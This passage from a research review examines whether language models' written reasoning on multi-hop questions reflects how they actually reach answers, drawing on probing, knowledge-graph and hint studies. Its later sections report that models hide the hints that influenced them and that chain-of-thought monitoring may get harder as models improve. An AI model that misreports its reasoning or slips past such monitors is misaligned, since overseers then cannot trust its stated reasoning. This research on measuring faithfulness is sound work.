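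During training, the model makes 32 attempts at each question. Each attempt gets an *advantage*, which is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PathRouter multiplies the advantage by the weight. For example, an advantage of +0.8 becomes +0.4 for a right answer without evidence, and an advantage of −1.0 becomes −0.3 for a wrong answer with evidence.

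The weights never make a positive advantage negative, so a model can still learn from a lucky answer, but more slowly. The reward also includes an evidence score, P, which counts half as much as the answer's F1. Other terms encourage the model to keep searching and penalise it for running out of turns or repeating searches.

When the student model finds too little evidence in an attempt, a fixed copy of the original model acts as its teacher. The teacher receives the correct passages and guides the wording of the student's reasoning and searches. It does not train the student on the final answer, because the student could learn to copy the answer without finding the evidence.

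#### What improved?

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with PathRouter averaged an F1 of 62.7 on six question-answering benchmarks, compared with 57.8 for Graph-R1, an earlier method that rewards only the answer. Smaller models gained about three points. The largest model gained more on multi-hop benchmarks such as MuSiQue (46.2 to 54.3) than on TriviaQA (71.9 to 72.3), whose questions need only one hop.

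Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on MuSiQue:

| Version | Answer F1 | Evidence score | Answer words missing from retrieved text | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 54.3 | 48.2 | 40.0% | 3.7 |
| Equal weights for all four classes | 51.2 | 44.0 | 44.0% | 3.6 |
| No evidence score in the reward | 53.6 | 42.5 | 44.1% | 3.6 |
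| No teacher | 51.6 | 48.7 | 40.9% | 3.0 |
| No bonus for continued searching | 26.8 | 16.2 | 62.0% | 1.0 |

Removing the evidence score from the reward lowered F1 by less than a point but the evidence score by almost six, so measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the difference. The bonus for continued searching mattered far more than the four classes, because without it the model stopped after one turn.

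#### Did the models use the evidence?

Wang and colleagues tested whether the models retrieved the evidence, which is more than most accuracy tests do, but not whether the answers depended on it. Their evidence score compares all the retrieved text with each correct passage s and averages the results:

P = (1/|S|) · Σ F1(retrieved text, s)

S is the set of correct passages, and the search counts as successful if P is at least 0.1. This threshold is so low that a model can easily pass with a whole hop missing. If a question needs two passages of equal length with no words in common, a model that retrieves only one of them gets an F1 of 1 for that passage and 0 for the other, so P is 0.5. SSR has the same weakness when it adds up attention over the path.

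The problem appears in one of the paper's own examples, which asks who directed a romantic comedy starring Ludacris and an actor from the television series *7th Heaven*. The PathRouter model identifies Barret Swatek as an actor in the series, generates the claim that Swatek appeared with Ludacris, and gives the correct answer, Garry Marshall. The paper labels this reasoning chain correct, but the cast list it quotes for the film, *New Year's Eve*, does not mention Swatek. The list includes Jessica Biel, a main actor in *7th Heaven*, who is probably the intended link. The attempt scored 0.111, just enough to count as having found the evidence.

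Another useful check is the share of answer words that are missing from the retrieved text, which was 40% for the full method on MuSiQue. Even a word that does appear there may have come from memory.

Other methods check the steps more closely. In *Search-P1* (2026), an evaluator model scores the outcome and checks whether the search follows its own plan and covers a set of reference steps. The evaluator in *PiCA* (2026) compares each search with the correct sub-question and sub-answer. It marks a step as a failure if the model's output describes a finding that is not in the search results. This rule should catch the mistake about Swatek.

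Even a perfect check of the search can't show that the model's answer depended on what it found. Showing that would take a deletion test, such as removing the passage with the governor's salary from the search results and seeing whether the model still answers $122,160.

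## Are shortcuts the reason stated reasoning is unfaithful?

Shortcuts explain some unfaithful reasoning, but not all of it. A model can take a shortcut and report it accurately, or follow every step and then report different ones. Experiments on small models have found signs of both.

### Four ways to arrive at City C

For the film question, there are at least four combinations of route and stated reasoning, which is faithful only if it matches the route:

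| How the model reached City C | What it wrote | Shortcut? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed both facts about P | "P directed Film A and was born in City C" | No | Yes |
| Recalled City C from training | "P directed Film A and was born in City C" | Yes | No |
| Recalled City C from training | "I associate Film A with City C" | Yes | Yes |
| Followed both facts about P | "Q stars in Film A and was born in City C" | No | No |

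Whether the written steps are *sound* is a separate matter. Sound steps are true, fit the question, and each start where the last one ended. They can come with a right or a wrong answer:

| | Sound steps | Unsound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | P directed Film A, P was born in City C, so City C | Q directed Film A, Q was born in City C, so City C |
| Wrong answer | P directed Film A, P was born in City C, so City D | Q directed Film A, Q was born in City D, so City D |

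A right answer after unsound steps suggests that the model reached it some other way. But unsound steps can still be faithful. If a model mistook Q for the director and wrote that down, its written steps accurately describe its mistake.

### Checking written steps against a graph

Soundness is the easier of the two to check, because it only requires comparing the text with known facts. *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) automated this check for six models. The questions came from ComplexWebQuestions and a similar benchmark, GrailQA, and most needed two hops. The prompt contained five worked examples but no facts about the question, so the models had to rely on memory.

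For each step a model wrote, the program looked for the closest triple in Freebase, a knowledge graph with about 126 million triples. A chain failed if any step had no close match, if a step did not start from the previous step's conclusion, or if the final answer was wrong. These are the F1 scores for four of the models:

| Model | ComplexWebQuestions, answers | ComplexWebQuestions, chains | GrailQA, answers | GrailQA, chains |
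|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 49.9 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 2.9 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.5 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 2.1 |

Across all six models, chains scored an average of 15.8 points below answers on ComplexWebQuestions and 16.4 points below on GrailQA. Since a chain can only pass if its answer is right, the gap roughly measures how many right answers came with unsound steps. By this estimate, about a quarter of ChatGPT's right answers on ComplexWebQuestions and more than 80% on GrailQA came with unsound steps.

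The GrailQA figure may be inaccurate because the program treats a true statement as an error if Freebase doesn't contain it, and assumes that each written step corresponds to one triple. Two human experts mostly agreed with the program on a sample of 100 responses, but all of them were ChatGPT's responses to ComplexWebQuestions.

Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that the gap grows with model size, and they suggest that larger models more often know the answer without having to reason. This fits the GrailQA results fairly well. But on ComplexWebQuestions, ChatGPT had a smaller gap (12.7 points) than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (13.1), and Vicuna had by far the largest gap (28.6).

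Nguyen and colleagues call a chain faithful if it passes their check, but the check tests soundness. A model that recalled City C directly and then added two true facts about P would pass, while one that accurately reported its mistake about the director would fail. If Q had also been born in City C, a chain through Q might pass too, because the check requires a connected path to the answer but does not compare its relations with those in the question. The results show that right answers often came with bad explanations, as we would expect if the models were recalling answers, but they do not show how the models found those answers.

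### Do written chains skip hops?

If skipped hops were the main problem with written reasoning, we would expect many chains to be too short. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, found that chains were more often too long. Human annotators read 1,080 responses from six reasoning models to questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They counted a hop each time a model took evidence from a new document, compared the total with the number needed, and put each response into one of seven categories:

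| Hops in the written chain | Categories |
|---|---|
| As many as needed | All correct, or some wrong |
| Too few | All correct, or some wrong |
| Too many | Irrelevant steps after the needed ones, or irrelevant steps before or among them |
| Any number | The model misunderstood the question |

An earlier version had one category for right answers reached in too few hops, labelled shortcuts, and another for answers with no written hops. Annotators had trouble telling shortcuts from faulty logic. In the final version, the category describes only the chain, and annotators recorded separately whether the answer was right.

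Models rarely answered correctly when their chains were missing hops, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes left out an intermediate hop on questions comparing two things and still got the answer right. The most common fault across models and datasets was too many hops. On four-hop MuSiQue questions, 73% of the smallest Qwen model's chains had irrelevant steps before or among the needed ones, as did 45% of Claude's. Models also produced fewer fully correct chains on questions that needed more hops. For the smallest Llama model, the share fell from 53% at two hops to 16% at three and 9% at four.

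Annotators also flagged *overthinking*, which meant including needless details or checking the same thing more than twice. This was separate from the seven categories, so a chain could have the right number of hops and still get the flag:

| Model | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1% | 22.7% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.9% | 18.7% | 53.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 19.1% | 12.0% | 41.7% |
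| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.2% | 29.3% | 48.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 30.9% | 28.0% | 50.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26.5% | 41.3% | 61.7% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that almost all right answers came from chains with exactly the right hops. This is hard to reconcile with their results for MuSiQue, where only 45–65% of the larger models' chains were fully correct but the answers were relatively accurate. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap between answer accuracy and the share of fully correct chains, so at least some of its right answers must have followed imperfect chains. Those chains probably had extra steps, since that was the most common fault.

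The length of a reasoning chain is weak evidence of whether it is faithful, since a model may ramble while accurately recording its search, or write a tidy two-hop chain to justify an answer it already had. Yadav and colleagues measured how well models wrote out their reasoning, so their results don't establish whether the models skipped hops without showing it.

### A model can use a hop that it cannot name

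One way to look for hidden skips is to ask about each hop separately. If a model fails to name the director of Film A but correctly answers where the film's director was born, it seems to have skipped the first hop.

In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) tried this with Gemma-3-27B. In one question, the model must name the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second gives the position. They had already removed questions that the models could answer when a needed document was missing, and they translated some documents so that the two could be in different languages.

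When everything was in English, 7% of the right answers came with a wrong answer to the first sub-question and a right answer to the second. The figure rose to 33% for questions in Chinese when at least one document was in another language.

But the first document still influenced the model in these cases. When the team removed words from the documents and measured the effect on the probability of the right answer, the first document accounted for at least a third of the total effect. Its share was usually higher when the model had failed the first sub-question than when it had answered everything correctly. Adding passages on topics similar to the first document's also hurt the model's performance more than adding unrelated ones.

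A model that fails to name the bridge entity has not necessarily skipped the hop. It may have identified Shirley Temple internally but answered the separate question incorrectly, or it may have used another clue in the first document. Meng and colleagues call these cases unfaithful, but they compared the model's answers to different questions and did not examine any explanation it gave.

The opposite problem also occurred. In up to 18% of the cases where the model got the full question wrong, it had answered both sub-questions correctly but failed to combine the two facts.

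### Direct links from the question to the answer

Other studies look for skipped hops inside the model. Pan and colleagues describe work by Ju and colleagues (2024) on *knowledge editing*, which changes a fact stored in a model. Suppose someone changes a model's stored director of Film A from P to Q. When asked where the film's director was born, the model should now give Q's birthplace, City D. If it still gives P's birthplace, City C, it may have a direct link from the film to that city. Ju and colleagues traced many such failures to neurons that linked the first entity in a chain directly to the last.

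Yang, Kassner and colleagues, who introduced the Scarlett Johansson example, used *Patchscopes* to look for the bridge entity. This method takes the model's hidden state at one token and layer and inserts it into a second prompt, such as "What is the following?" If the model then outputs "P", the hidden state probably contained information about P.

According to Pan and colleagues, this study found that models represented the bridge entity when they reasoned through both hops, but not on questions that were open to shortcuts. Accuracy fell to little more than a third when the researchers removed those questions. Another study in the survey, by Biran and colleagues (2024), found that models identified the bridge entity in early layers and used it in later layers to find the answer. Some errors occurred because the model completed the first hop too late, and feeding information from later layers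 back into earlier ones could correct them.

These results suggest a test for unfaithful explanations. If a model writes that it went through P, researchers could look for P in its early layers and for City C in later ones. The test would work only if models resolve the hops in order.

### The answer can appear before the steps

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that this order can break down on longer questions. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops, keeping only those where a model answered both the full question and every single-hop question correctly. They then used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity became readable. These are the average layers for Llama 3:

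| Question | Bridge entities, in order | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three hops | 4.1, 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Four hops | 5.6, 5.6, 4.1 | 4.2 |

The bridge entities were read at the token for the question's subject, and the final answer at the question's last token. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared well before the answer, as the earlier studies would predict. On four-hop questions, the answer appeared before the first two bridge entities. The pattern was less clear in GPT-J, where the answer to four-hop questions appeared after all three bridge entities, at layer 9.5 on average, though only 42 questions met the conditions for this test.

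Liu and colleagues suggest that models recall many related facts at once, including the possible answer, and that deeper layers then select among them. They compare the answer's early appearance to intuition, and think a shortcut occurs when the model answers directly from this early signal.

One experiment tested whether models rely on an early trace of the answer by adding noise to the subject of the question and copying individual internal states from that disrupted run into a normal one. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the end of the question did more harm than disrupting them at the subject, especially on longer questions. The same disruption at the end of the question did much less harm in Llama 3. Llama 3, the stronger model, may therefore have an early trace of the answer without relying on it very much.

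These results make it harder to detect a shortcut from the order in which entities appear. A model might have City C available early and still need P to confirm it. Patchscopes runs the hidden state through the model a second time, so some of what it reveals could come from that extra processing. Both models were small, and Liu and colleagues do not claim the pattern holds at every size.

The findings also suggest that stated reasoning can be slightly unfaithful even when the model skips no hop. A model might write "First I found the director, then I found the birthplace" when it actually recalled both facts more or less together and then checked that they fitted. It would have used the right evidence but misreported the order. This would hardly matter to most users, but it means that a mismatch between the text and the internal process isn't always a sign of a shortcut.

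### Comparing the explanation with the model's internal states

In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how shortcuts relate to explanations. They asked three Gemma 2 models and a Mistral model two-hop questions without supplying any facts, then asked each model for a simple explanation of its answer. For example, a model that correctly named Sweden as the country of *Persona*'s director should explain that Ingmar Bergman directed the film.

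Another language model extracted the bridge entity from the explanation. The team then used Patchscopes to look for the same entity in the hidden states that the model had formed while reading the question. They counted the explanation as faithful if they found it. This gives five possible outcomes for a right answer:

| Bridge entity in the explanation | Found inside the model | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemma 27B | Mistral 7B |
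|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The same entity | 40.3% | 54.0% | 62.4% | 50.9% |
| Right | Not found | 17.7% | 20.0% | 15.3% | 19.3% |
| Wrong | The same wrong entity | 8.1% | 6.8% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| Wrong | The right entity instead | 6.1% | 4.2% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Wrong | Neither entity | 27.8% | 14.9% | 12.8% | 20.6% |

Bhan and colleagues attribute the last row to shortcuts, because the model gave the right answer with no sign of the intermediate step and then named the wrong step. The third row shows a different route, which the model seems to have reported accurately. In the fourth row, the model apparently found the right bridge entity but named another. This resembles the case where a model follows both facts about P but credits Q, although the test did not measure whether the model also completed the second hop.

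Most unfaithful explanations seem to occur when the model skips a hop. For the largest Gemma model, 31.2% of explanations were unfaithful, and in about nine-tenths of these the right bridge entity was missing inside the model. But the method itself creates part of this connection. Explanations in the second row name the right entity, so they count as unfaithful only because the team could not find that entity inside the model.

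We can avoid this problem by looking only at unfaithful explanations that name the wrong entity (the last two rows). For the largest Gemma model, the right entity was missing in about 81% of these cases, compared with about 35% of all its right answers. The association is real, but it doesn't show that the shortcut caused the false explanation. If a model hasn't learned who directed the film, it can't represent the director or name them afterwards, but it may still guess the country correctly. The missing knowledge would then cause both the shortcut and the false explanation.

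#### Does a missing entity mean a skipped hop?

Failing to find an entity is also weak evidence that the model did not use it. The team searched only at the last token of the first entity, in seven layers, and the model may have worked out the director somewhere else. Finding the entity does not prove that the answer depended on it either. In their text classification experiments, Bhan and colleagues removed concepts from the models' internal states and measured the effect, but did not do this for two-hop questions.

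Their results on Socrates, the benchmark that Yang, Kassner and colleagues built to exclude shortcuts, add to this doubt. If a missing bridge entity usually meant a shortcut, the correct bridge entity should appear more often on Socrates. But it appeared in 36.4% of the largest Gemma model's right answers there, compared with 64.9% on the main dataset. The comparison is inconclusive because the model got only 3.4% of the Socrates questions right, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Still, it suggests that the method misses many hops or that a missing entity often has another cause.

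#### Correcting the explanation

Bhan and colleagues also tried to make explanations more faithful by shifting the Gemma models' internal states in a direction associated with faithful explanations. This corrected 9–11% of the unfaithful explanations overall. It corrected 40–58% of those in the fourth row, where the right entity was already present inside the model, but only 9–11% of those in the last row, where neither entity was present.

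This fits the idea that the fourth row contains cases where the model failed to report something it had already worked out. Part of the difference is expected because an explanation can be faithful only if it names an entity that the team can find inside the model, and in the fourth row the obvious candidate was available.

The results may not apply to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Bhan and colleagues asked for explanations after the models had answered, when the text could no longer affect the answer. The models were also fairly weak at the task, with accuracy between 7% and 22% on the main dataset.

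### Newer models can do more without writing

Current models can probably do much more reasoning internally than the small models in these experiments. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that the ability to reason without written steps improved as base models got better at predicting text, and that some changes to model architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could make models better at controlling what appears in their written reasoning, which is a different ability.

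OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect indicators of how easily people can monitor a model through its written reasoning, but concludes that monitoring will become harder as models improve. The findings concern reasoning in general and do not measure how often current models complete a particular hop internally.

A model can use every supporting fact without writing out its steps, so unwritten reasoning is not necessarily a shortcut. If a model has to write "P" before it can find City C, writing the wrong name could lead it to the wrong city. But a model that can find City C without writing anything could add almost any explanation afterwards and still answer correctly. Better internal reasoning could therefore reduce shortcuts while making written reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model did.

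### Hints that models use but do not mention

Experiments with hints give clearer evidence that misreporting can be a separate failure. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer when the hint is added, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

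*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites two studies showing that hints or biased prompts can change a model's answer without the model mentioning them in its reasoning. Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran the first, and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran the second, on reasoning models.

In the film example, a researcher might add "I think the answer is City D" to the prompt. Suppose the model changes its answer from City C to City D and writes that Q directed the film and was born there. Following the hint could count as a shortcut, since the model no longer answers from the facts about P. But the model could have followed the hint and written "I am relying on your suggestion". The experiment counts the response as unfaithful because it doesn't mention the hint.

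Hint experiments therefore test what models report, not the structure of their reasoning. They do not show whether a model skipped a hop, and a model could pass by mentioning the hint even if it ignored every fact in the graph. One advantage they have over looking for an entity in the hidden states is that researchers know what they added to the prompt and can measure its effect on the answer.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families could leave out what had influenced them even when they needed to write out their reasoning to answer. This suggests that misreporting doesn't only happen when a model already has its answer and writes the reasoning afterwards to justify it. Forcing a model to work through the steps in writing may prevent some shortcuts, but it doesn't guarantee a complete account.

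### Would removing shortcuts make explanations faithful?

The evidence supports treating shortcuts and misreporting as separate failures that often occur together. A shortcut gives the model something to misreport, but its explanation is unfaithful only if it describes reasoning the model did not use. It is much less clear what share of unfaithful explanations would disappear if models stopped taking shortcuts.

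Tao and colleagues' rebuilt questions are a good way to test whether shortcuts make stated reasoning unfaithful, because correct answers to them nearly always depended on every supporting fact. Researchers could ask the same models to write out their reasoning on the original and rebuilt versions. Counting explanations that cite an unnecessary fact would not be enough. The rebuilt questions have almost no unnecessary facts on the path, so that count would fall even if the models were no better at reporting their reasoning.

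A fairer test would add the same kind of hint to both versions of the questions and look only at answers the hint changed. If the models' explanations mentioned the hint much more often on the rebuilt questions, removing shortcuts would appear to improve explanations in general. If the rates were about equal, better multi-hop questions would make the models use the evidence without making their explanations any more trustworthy.
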